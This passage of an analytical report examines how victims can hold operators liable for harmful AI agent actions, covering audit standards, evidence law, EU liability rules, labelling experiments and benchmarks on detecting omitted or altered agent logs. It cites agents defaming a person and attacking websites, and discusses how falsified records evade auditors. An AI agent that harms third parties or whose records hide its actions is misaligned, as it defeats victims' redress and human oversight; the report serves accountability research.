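The design provides weaker evidence of the operator's instructions. The user's side produces the record of prompts and approvals, so a firm that ran its own agent would supply the evidence of what it told the agent to do. An independent auditing service could sign and register that record, but that would help only if the firm submitted the real prompts. Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what it saw, or with collusion among all the parties.

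The shared identifier could also let services link one person's activities, which is Flanagan's worry. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only certain auditors can read it. If it were encrypted, the accountant would need one of those auditors to take up her complaint.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session that could lead to a working group to write the standards. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft co-proposed the session. Thomas Fossati, quoted in the IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* thread, saw "quite a lot of overlap" between the proposal and existing work, including OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's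 public history gives no reason.

The IETF held a session on the proposal at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter and ruled out presentations of specific solutions. Writing afterward about this and related work on agent identity, Flanagan suspected that deciding when to use such mechanisms and what information to send through them would be at least as hard as developing them.

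## The case for holding operators liable whether or not they signed

Outside records help the accountant only if a mail service or website keeps them, and few have much reason to do that for her. Another approach is to make denial less useful to the firm. If the law holds a firm liable for whatever its agent does, the firm gains little by withholding a signature. It also gains little by losing its log if a court can assume that any record the firm should have but can't produce would have hurt its case.

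The first of these rules already applies to employers. A company can owe damages for a letter that an employee wrote at work, even if no manager signed or read it. Courts have less experience with AI agents, and each law that might apply to the tenth email leaves the firm something it can deny.

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. Its answer suggested that travellers could apply for the airline's bereavement fare after flying. Air Canada's employees later told Moffatt that this was wrong. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the regular fare and the supposed bereavement fare, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

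In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on that site, whether or not a chatbot produced it.

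Moffatt still had to prove the rest of a claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, that meant showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot.

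A firm's agent writing from the firm's email account is in much the same position as a chatbot on an airline's website. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal, but if they did, the firm couldn't avoid liability by treating its agent as a separate party.

The accountant's claim would be for defamation, since she never relied on the email. The rules differ between countries, but she would generally have to show that the email was about her, that it would damage her reputation and that the firm sent it to someone else. In the US, a private person usually also has to show that the publisher was at least careless. The firm could say that it had set up its agent sensibly and had no reason to expect it to lie about anyone. Without a log of the firm's instructions to the agent, she would struggle to prove otherwise. The firm would have trouble too, because the log might be its best evidence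 that those instructions were proper.

Nobody in Moffatt's case disputed where the words came from, and Business Law Today reports that Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". In the accountant's case, the firm says the email she has is a forgery. A rule that makes firms answer for their agents gives them more reason to make that claim. Saying that they did not direct the agent becomes a poor defence, so a firm that wants to avoid paying will prefer to deny that the agent was its own. The accountant would then need the mail service's records or a DKIM signature to take her claim any further.

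### When the firm has lost the log

US federal courts have a rule for electronic evidence that goes missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015, applies if all of the following are true:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one.
2. The information is gone because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
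3. Nobody can restore it or replace it from another source.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", as quoted in *Amended Rule 37(e)*. But for an adverse inference, an assumption that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of that evidence. Allman (2024), in a paper for the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, calls this "specific intent".

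Before the change, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The new rule ended this for electronic evidence but did not change the law on physical evidence. In those courts, a firm that carelessly shredded its only printout of the tenth email might therefore be treated more harshly than one that carelessly deleted the log.

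What the accountant could get under Rule 37(e) depends on what happened to the log entry for the tenth email.

| What the firm did | What the judge could do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Never logged the email | Nothing, because the firm has lost no record |
| Deleted the entry on its usual schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit | Nothing, because the firm had no duty yet to preserve it |
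| Deleted it after she threatened to sue, but the mail service has an equivalent record | Nothing, because she can use that record instead |
| Deleted it carelessly after she threatened to sue, and no substitute exists | Order measures to offset the harm, such as payment of some of her costs |
| Deleted it after she threatened to sue, to keep it from her, and no substitute exists | Presume that the entry was unfavourable to the firm, tell a jury to do so, or even decide the case against the firm |

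The last row would help her a lot, because a court could presume that the missing entry showed the agent sending the email, which the firm denies. If the firm had also destroyed its prompts, the court could presume that those were damaging too.

But the conditions are strict. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona confirmed that a court can punish a party under the 2015 rule only for losing electronic evidence it had a duty to preserve. The judge had chaired the committee that developed the rule.

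Intent is also hard to prove. In *Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019), an employee of One DC, one of the plaintiffs, had deleted relevant files after the lawsuit began. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to throw One DC out of the case. The court did not find that One DC had meant to deprive them of the files, and awarded only some fees and costs. The evidence in that case was lost by a plaintiff, and the accountant likewise has to keep her copy of the email as carefully as the firm has to keep its log.

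She might infer intent from the details. If the firm blames a storage migration, but only the tenth entry disappeared, the day after her lawyer's letter arrived, a judge may not believe the firm. A hash chain or a numbered log would help her show that the entry once existed. A firm that kept no such log, or kept one full of accidental gaps, would leave her with much less evidence.

Rule 37(e) applies only in federal court. An accountant suing a small firm in her own state would probably have to do so in state court, and rules on lost evidence vary from state to state.

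### The EU's presumption that a product was defective

An EU court will soon be able to draw a conclusion against a company without finding that it meant to hide anything. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, including software. It covers products that first go on the market or into commercial use after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May changed that date from 9 December, which is still the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. Agents already on sale before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive.

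Under the new rules, a claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form the claimant can understand, which would matter if the evidence were thousands of lines of tool calls. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant may try to rebut this.

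The accountant's claim would fail before she got that far, because the European Union's directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It doesn't cover a damaged reputation or lost clients. If the email had made her ill with depression, she could claim for the illness and for income she lost because of it. Otherwise she would have to rely on national defamation law, which the directive doesn't change.

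The firm may also be the wrong defendant. Most of the liability falls on manufacturers, and a firm that rents its agent from a software company isn't one. A firm does count as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's agent and then puts it into service. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, so hobbyists would not be liable for what other people did with their software.

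Suppose instead that the firm built its own agent, and the tenth email carried a faulty file that wiped the accountant's family photographs. She could bring a claim. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss. The email and a technician's report would probably make her claim plausible enough to entitle her to the firm's log. If the firm had the log and refused to hand it over, the court would presume that the agent was defective, whatever the firm's motive. It would also presume that the defect caused her loss if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

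The firm could still say that the email came from someone else. Presuming that an agent was defective doesn't establish that the agent sent the email. If technical complexity made that link excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the link too, but only if she showed that it was likely.

She would also do worse if the firm had never kept a log. It would have nothing to disclose, so its silence would not trigger the presumption.

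### When nobody knows whom to sue

A court can't order an unknown person to produce a log, and it can't hold a missing log against them. Scott Shambaugh could not have used Rule 37(e) or the directive to find out who was running the agent that attacked him.

In the US, a victim can often sue an unidentified defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website to hand over its records on an account. GitHub might have had an email address and some connection records for MJ Rathbun. If the operator had used a throwaway address and hidden their location, those records would not have identified them. The operator might also avoid liability by staying anonymous until the deadline to sue passes, which for defamation is generally a year from publication in places such as England and California.

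The European Union's directive has more generous time limits. The claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, who the responsible company is, although her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If she can't identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself.

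Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents, under which a mail host or model provider would have to name the customer behind a harmful output or pay for the damage. Hosts would respond by checking every customer's identity, including the identities of whistleblowers and dissidents. And if an operator ran an open model and a mail server at home, the victim would have no supplier to ask.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

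Most recent US proposals would hold the model's developer liable, which at least gives the victim a defendant with a known name and enough money to pay.

The most ambitious bill is the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the bill as a floor that would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. It concentrates on safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers over the most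 capable models, known as frontier models.

If the final text covered defamation and the model behind the firm's agent, the accountant could claim from the developer even though the firm hadn't signed. She would first have to show which model wrote the email, and Rathbun's habit of switching between providers would have made that difficult. The developer could then answer that the firm had ordered the false claim, so the model had done what its user intended. Like many of these disputes, this one would depend on the prompts, but here the party with a copy, the developer, might want to produce them. A developer facing liability has a reason to keep records of what its customers asked for.

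Two other US proposals date from October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would not cover a defamatory email. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The White House also said it preferred lawsuits to new rules, but experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) doubted that existing US law covers agents that go rogue.

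An Australian proposal comes closer to plain operator liability. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. Neely's *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026) summarises recommendation 22 as saying that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. This would plainly include a firm whose agent writes to its clients, but the recommendation is advice to the government and doesn't itself change the law. It also doesn't settle what the accountant would have to prove, or how a court should treat a missing log.

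### Whether operators would keep fewer records

Under these rules, an operator's lawyer could advise keeping as few records as possible. Courts can sanction a firm under Rule 37(e) for deleting a log it should have kept for litigation, but not for never having kept one. The EU's duty to disclose covers only evidence that exists. If courts penalize firms for gaps in their logs but not for having no logs at all, a cautious firm will stop logging.

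A simple calculation shows when this would pay. Let r be the share of complaints for which a full log would show that the firm was to blame, and let s be the share that the firm would lose if it had no log. If every lost case costs the same, and logging itself is cheap, the firm does better with a log only when:

s > r

Suppose ten people complain about a firm's emails and four of them are right, so r is 40%. With a full log, the firm loses those four cases. Without one, perhaps only two of the four can prove their claims, so s is 20% and the firm saves money by not logging. A penalty for gaps in existing logs doesn't change this, because it doesn't apply to a firm that keeps no log.

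Now suppose the law requires a log, and courts presume that any missing entry would have supported the complaint. If the firm keeps no log and can rebut that presumption in three of the ten cases, it loses the other seven, so s is 70%. The firm is better off keeping a log and losing four.

The main reply to the objection that a presumption needs a duty to log alongside it is that the presumption already gives firms a reason to log. This works well for firms that are seldom at fault. But a firm facing ten complaints, nine of them justified, would lose nine cases with a log and seven without, so it would still prefer not to have one. A separate fine for failing to log could remove that advantage.

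These numbers are invented, and it is too early to know how companies will respond to the EU's new rules. Firms also want logs for their own reasons, such as finding bugs or proving that an email is a forgery. They may be more likely to log very little than to stop logging altogether, for example by recording that a message went out but not its text, or by deleting everything after a month. A duty to log would therefore have to specify what each entry contains and how long the firm keeps it. The EU AI Act's six-month retention period would end well before the three years that the product liability directive gives people to sue.

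A duty to keep logs could fit within the European Union's existing directive, which requires courts to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. If the logging duty counted as such a requirement, the claimant could use a missing log against a company that had nothing to disclose. A company could argue that logging rules help people investigate harm but don't protect anyone from it, though lawmakers could settle this by stating the duty's purpose. In the US, Rule 37(e) depends on whether a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, so a general duty to log might not trigger it. Congress or the states would probably have to write the presumption into the law that created the duty.

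Honest firms would need a realistic way to rebut the presumption. Logs can have accidental gaps, as Dai and colleagues found with SWE-agent, and a presumption that ignored intent would count these against the operator. A firm that sent its email through an outside service could use that service's records as a rebuttal, so the presumption would give operators a reason to have an outside party keep records too.

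Lawmakers would also have to decide which agents need a log. Neely thinks a chat history is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but would ask for proper records once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. The firm's agent would need proper records because it sent a client a price quote. If the logging duty applied to each email separately, the quote would need an entry, but the remark about the accountant might not, since it did none of these things. The duty should therefore cover everything such an agent sends to outsiders.

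## Do people treat a missing signature as a warning?

A legal duty to log would be unnecessary if withholding a signature already hurt operators more than it helped them. That depends on how recipients respond to unsigned messages. The unravelling argument for voluntary attestation assumes that they will think the worst of anyone who stays silent, and several experiments provide evidence on whether people do.

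### Silence in a disclosure game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, even though in theory they should gain nothing by staying silent. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they hadn't been told.

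The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Receivers thought silence was better news than it was and acted in line with that belief, so their mistake wasn't just carelessness. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much the senders withheld. Senders seem to have stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too favorably.

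It doesn't take many trusting receivers to make silence pay. Suppose the sender's information is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. A sceptical receiver takes silence to mean 1, while a trusting one guesses the average, 3. If n is the share of receivers who are trusting, the average guess after silence is:

1 × (1 − n) + 3 × n = 1 + 2n

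A sender with a 2 gains from silence only if more than half of receivers are trusting, while a sender with a 1 gains if any are. By the same logic, operators with worse emails to disown need fewer trusting readers to gain from leaving them unsigned.

Unlike the managers in Dye's model, every sender in this game had something to disclose, so receivers didn't have to consider that a silent sender might have nothing to disclose. The accountant's client does have to consider an innocent explanation for a missing signature, because some firms have no signing key.

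The finding applies to receivers who get no repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn what senders usually withhold when they stay silent, if they repeatedly find out afterward. But someone who gets one defamatory email from a stranger's agent has no earlier cases to learn from.

### Headlines that nobody had checked

In the disclosure game, the person with something to hide decided whether to stay silent. On social media, a third party usually decides which posts get a label, and readers can take a missing label as a sign that nothing is wrong with the post.

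In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 24 news headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, those six scored 0.187 for perceived accuracy, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in a control group that saw no warnings. The other six scored 0.229, slightly higher than in the control group. Some readers took the missing warning to mean that a fact-checker had approved the headline.

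A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used more noticeable labels and asked participants which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true headlines. The researchers told each group what the labels meant and that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines.

| Headlines without a label | Would share, if false | Would share, if true |
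|---|---|---|
| No headline has a label | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Some others say "FALSE" | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| Some others say "FALSE" or "TRUE" | 26.9% | 35.2% |

The extra trust in the second row was partly reasonable, because 16 of that group's 20 unlabelled headlines were true. It was misplaced for the other four, which were false. In the third row, four of the eight unlabelled headlines were true, so participants could not tell from a missing label whether a headline was true. In the second group, 38.3% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% in the third.

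The third row is the closest to signing, because a signature, like a "TRUE" stamp, is something a reader would want to see. When approving labels were common, people became less willing to share headlines that lacked one. However, sharing of unlabeled false headlines fell by only 2.9 percentage points, less than a fifth of the 16.1-point drop when false headlines in the same group were stamped "FALSE". The missing label also reduced sharing of true headlines at least as much as false ones, which is a problem for honest operators who don't sign.

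The comparison with signing is imperfect, and 2.9 points could be too low or too high. Participants knew that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines, so they had an innocent explanation for a missing label. A client who knows that the operator reads emails before choosing which to sign has more reason to worry about an unsigned one. But the group also saw "FALSE" stamps, which may have made everyone more wary. No group saw only approving labels, as recipients of signed and unsigned emails would. Also, unlike a headline stamped "TRUE", a signed email can still be false.

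Pennycook and colleagues also warn that a scheme that labels only bad content can backfire. In their second experiment, a warning in the "FALSE"-only group cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and a missing warning raised it by 6.4. If t is the share of false headlines that get a warning, total sharing falls only when:

13.7t > 6.4(1 − t)

This means fact-checkers have to catch about a third of false headlines before the warnings do more good than harm. A public list of harmful agents could have the same problem if people assumed that any agent not on it had a clean record.

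### When only some AI content has a label

Newer studies test labels that say AI made something. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed Instagram-style posts with images to people in Germany. Labelling some AI images made people slightly more likely to think the unlabelled ones were authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as the drop in perceived authenticity for an image that carried a label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

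In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling AI images affected belief in the claims that came with the images. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true, and half the images were AI-generated. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. For the remaining group, a third of the labels were wrong, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did.

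People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. But they more often believed false claims illustrated with human-made images, most of which had no label. They also doubted true claims more when the image carried an AI label. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People seem to have taken an AI label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true, although the label describes only the image.

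In the group where a third of the labels were wrong, 72% of participants said they had noticed AI images without labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said the same. So most people suspected that labels were missing but had little idea whether any actually were, and they went on relying on the labels anyway. A client could likewise believe that firms hide things and still not notice that a particular email lacks a signature.

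This result may not carry over to email. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled items when they tested AI labels on text headlines. Even a label that people notice and believe may not change their minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Of those told who wrote it, 94.6% believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the message persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of UK adults, did find that people judged labelled text less accurate. Neither study tested an accusation against a named person.

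People also have to know that they are looking at a mix of signed and unsigned messages. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the profiles attributed to AI less only when they thought they were seeing both human-written and AI-written profiles. The accountant's client might react to an unsigned email after nine signed ones, but a reader who came across the attack on Scott Shambaugh had no signed posts to compare it with.

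Images can also look fake to people when they have no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a real news agency photo or a similar AI image. Some of the real photos had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photo was synthetic. Participants who thought their picture was synthetic rated the news outlet about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photo was real. The labels did little to correct their mistakes.

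A signature on an agent's email could tell the client both that the firm vouches for the email's origin and that software wrote it. If firms sign their agents' emails but not their employees', a client who sees no signature might suspect that the firm is hiding something. The client might equally assume that a person wrote the email, and trust it more. The partial labelling studies give some reason to fear the second reaction, at least for images.

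### When the accused says it is fake

If the client does notice the missing signature and asks about it, the firm can say the email is a forgery. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants saw a report of a real politician saying something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a reply, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what's true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

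When the report was in writing, the two replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first study, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain the effect.

The denials had a less consistent effect on whether people believed the report. Three of the studies found no significant change. In the fifth, participants answered more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed he or she had fell from 44% to 36% with one denial and 35% with the other. A firm could therefore keep some clients' goodwill without convincing them that the email was fake.

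False denials mostly failed against video. There was a gain in only one of four tests, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the reply blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. The written reports were transcripts of the same clips, so participants got the same words with weaker evidence. The comparison isn't perfect, because the replies to the videos claimed that the clips were deepfakes, which may be harder to believe than a claim that a written story is untrue.

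Calling the report misinformation also had no clear advantage over a plain denial. In a study with 2,996 participants, it raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but the 0.06 difference from a plain denial could have been chance. People have probably been getting away with plain denials for a long time, and the firm wouldn't need to mention AI to make one.

The tenth email is text, the format in which denials worked best. Unlike the politicians, the firm can also point to nine signed emails, but none of these experiments tested whether that makes a denial more convincing. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politicians' gain. For the accountant, the equivalent of a fact-check would be a DKIM signature or the mail service's records, so her best reply to the denial depends on evidence that the operator didn't choose to provide.

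### Banks, platforms and email programs

Nearly all of these participants were individuals looking at text, pictures or a sender's choice in a game. A bank, a platform or another company's software can apply a fixed rule, such as refusing unsigned requests, so it doesn't have to work out what a missing signature means each time.

A bank also gets the feedback that the receivers in Jin and colleagues' study lacked. If 17% of unsigned messages are harmful, a person who receives five has about a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and could then reasonably conclude that signatures don't matter. At the same rate, a bank that handles 1,000 unsigned payment requests would see about 170 harmful ones and could set its rule accordingly. The case for voluntary attestation is therefore much stronger for payments and website access than for messages to people.

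An email program that recognised the firm's address could display a notice that the firm usually signs its messages but hasn't signed this one. Pennycook's results suggest that such a notice would affect readers more than showing nothing. It might even protect the accountant's reputation by making the client doubt the email's claims about her. But the client could also take the notice to mean that the email didn't come from the firm, which is what the firm wants people to think. And if most honest agents still didn't sign, a notice on every unsigned message would appear constantly, while one limited to firms that usually sign would give other operators a reason not to start signing.

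### The result that would vindicate voluntary attestation

An experiment could test the voluntary position by showing people emails from named firms, some signed and some not, and explaining that each firm chooses what to sign. Participants would estimate the chance that an unsigned email was harmful and say whether they thought the firm had sent it. They would get no feedback, because most people who receive a harmful email from an agent won't have had much practice at judging one.

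The researchers would vary how often harmless emails went unsigned and tell participants the rate. Suppose 2% of emails were harmful and firms never signed those. An unsigned email would then have a 67% chance of being harmful if 1% of harmless emails were unsigned, and a 3.9% chance if half were. Participants who estimated about 2% in both cases would be ignoring the missing signature, so firms could safely withhold it. Those who estimated 67% in both cases would be punishing firms that had innocent reasons not to sign.

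Voluntary attestation would be vindicated if people came close to both figures and still held the firm responsible after it called the email a fake. Other participants, playing the operators with money at stake, would also have to respond by signing everything at the moment of sending. If they kept withholding signatures from harmful emails and profited from it, market pressure would not be enforcing signing. On the existing evidence, operators seem more likely to profit from withholding when the reader is a person seeing one message from a stranger. Voluntary attestation could well work when the reader is a bank that has tracked thousands of unsigned requests.

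## Can an omitted action be detected?

Nobody can detect an omitted action from the operator's log alone, however many signatures it carries. Detection depends on who else kept a record. A record outside the operator's control can expose a single missing email. If there are several incomplete records, statisticians can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them, but the estimate is unreliable when someone has chosen what to leave out.

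### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that an operator's own log can't show that every action followed a stated rule. Take a rule that the agent must never accuse a named person of wrongdoing. The firm claims that every email its agent sent that day followed the rule, and gives an auditor a signed log of nine harmless emails. Two histories fit this log:

- The agent sent nine emails, all harmless.
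- The agent sent ten emails. The tenth accused the accountant of stealing, and the firm never logged it.

The log, including every digest, is identical whether the agent sent nine emails or ten, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. Calling the claim true would be wrong if the agent sent ten, and calling it false would be wrong if it sent nine. Zhao calls a method sound if it never gives a wrong verdict of either kind, so a sound method can only answer that the log isn't enough to decide.

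A longer log doesn't make an omission easier to detect. A log of 9,000 harmless emails would look the same if the agent had also sent an accusation that nobody logged. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by an outsider don't help either, because they protect the integrity of only the entries the firm submitted and can't show that the log is complete.

Zhao's model generously assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents any. The proof applies only if omitting the email would leave every record the auditor reads unchanged. If no email can leave until its log entry exists, as in the kind of system that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) measures, there can't be an unlogged tenth email. But the auditor would need evidence that the firm ran such a system all day and had no other way to send email, and the log can't provide that.

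Haeberlen and Kuznetsov proved a more general version in *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009). They showed that in a network where some computers may break the rules, no method can reliably detect a fault if everything the honest computers saw also fits a history in which nobody broke the rules.

Sometimes the honest computers can detect that something went wrong but can't identify which computer did it. In one of their examples, two computers should each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them up and reports the total. If the report is 23, at least one of the three has broken the rules, but the recipient can't tell which. The shared email account in Zhao's case leaves an auditor with the same problem.

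Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also found that omissions are harder to prove than forbidden messages. A computer that sends a forbidden message gives its accusers signed evidence, but there is "no self-contained proof of an omission fault", because a missing message may still arrive. If everyone knows the longest a message can take, the accusers can wait that long. A duty to log therefore needs a deadline, such as one minute after sending. Without one, a firm with no entry for the tenth email could say it had not logged that email yet.

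### One outside record can refute the claim

The auditor would need a record that would have shown any accusation the agent sent to support the firm's claim. The accountant needs much less evidence to refute it, because reliable evidence of one accusation is enough. If the mail service confirms that the firm's agent sent the tenth email, the claim is false, regardless of what the nine signed entries contain or how many other records are missing.

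This works because the violation is in the text of the email. A claim that a manager approved every email would be harder to refute, because the violation would be a missing approval. Under Zhao, an auditor can conclude that nobody gave an approval only if the log that should hold it is complete for the period. The firm's approval log would have the same weakness as its email log, so the approvals would have to come from a system that the firm's agent team doesn't control.

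Financial auditing standards distinguish whether recorded events happened from whether the books record every event. To test for missing events, auditors start from outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and look for matching entries in the books. An auditor of the firm's agent could similarly start from the agent's emails in clients' inboxes and look for each one in the log. Checking each log entry against the inboxes would find emails the firm had invented but not those it had omitted.

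Outside records have already exposed agent activity that an operator had not disclosed. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers, without needing OpenAI's logs, found traces of agents seemingly built by OpenAI on other organisations' websites. Until then, OpenAI had released details only of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

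Such traces don't always identify an operator. Two of the five entries in *Incident Investigations*, the nonprofit Transluce's list of agent activity found on the public internet, are marked "Model and operator unknown". Finding no outside record proves even less. Figuera says of Sello that an owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where no service issued receipts.

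### How well readers notice a changed record

A log can still contain clues to an omitted action. If the client had replied to the tenth email, for example, the log might show the reply without the email it answered. Dai and colleagues' *Hearsay* benchmark tested how well people and AI models notice when someone has changed an agent's record.

They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks reproduced failures from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software bugs. For 115 of the resulting records, they made a copy with one item removed, changed or added. The changes were careful enough that a strong AI model, shown an original and its copy side by side, did no better than chance at picking out the altered one. Other readers then judged one record at a time.

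| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records as suspect, so an auditor who used it would accuse many honest firms.

The researchers also gave Claude and DeepSeek the 28 falsified records from their hash-chain test, along with some honest ones, and asked whether each record was faithful. Neither model could tell an omission from an honest record. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did much better with invented sentences, which Claude flagged in all 14 records that had one and DeepSeek in 11.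 This is probably because an invented sentence can contradict the rest of the record, while an omission may leave no contradiction to find.

The records were still useful for other purposes. The three models correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had a record, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But they also overestimated how well the records supported their answers, overstating the share of their quoted evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. The firm's log could similarly give a judge a clear and convincing account of the day that leaves out the tenth email.

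Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks, and none would give the judge anything to check that account against, because the harness alone wrote the records in each one. Thirteen kept no record suited to an audit, and the other three kept just an append-only log.

### Comparing the record with a second ledger

Dai and colleagues then added a separate process that kept its own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, which programs ran, and which files changed. They compared this ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and entries found only in the record had been invented or changed.

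The comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check. In a stricter test, the researchers set their rules before any records existed and used a model from another vendor. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. In the 84 unaltered records, it reported no inventions or changes, but it reported omissions in 15. Those omissions were genuine, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls that the model made.

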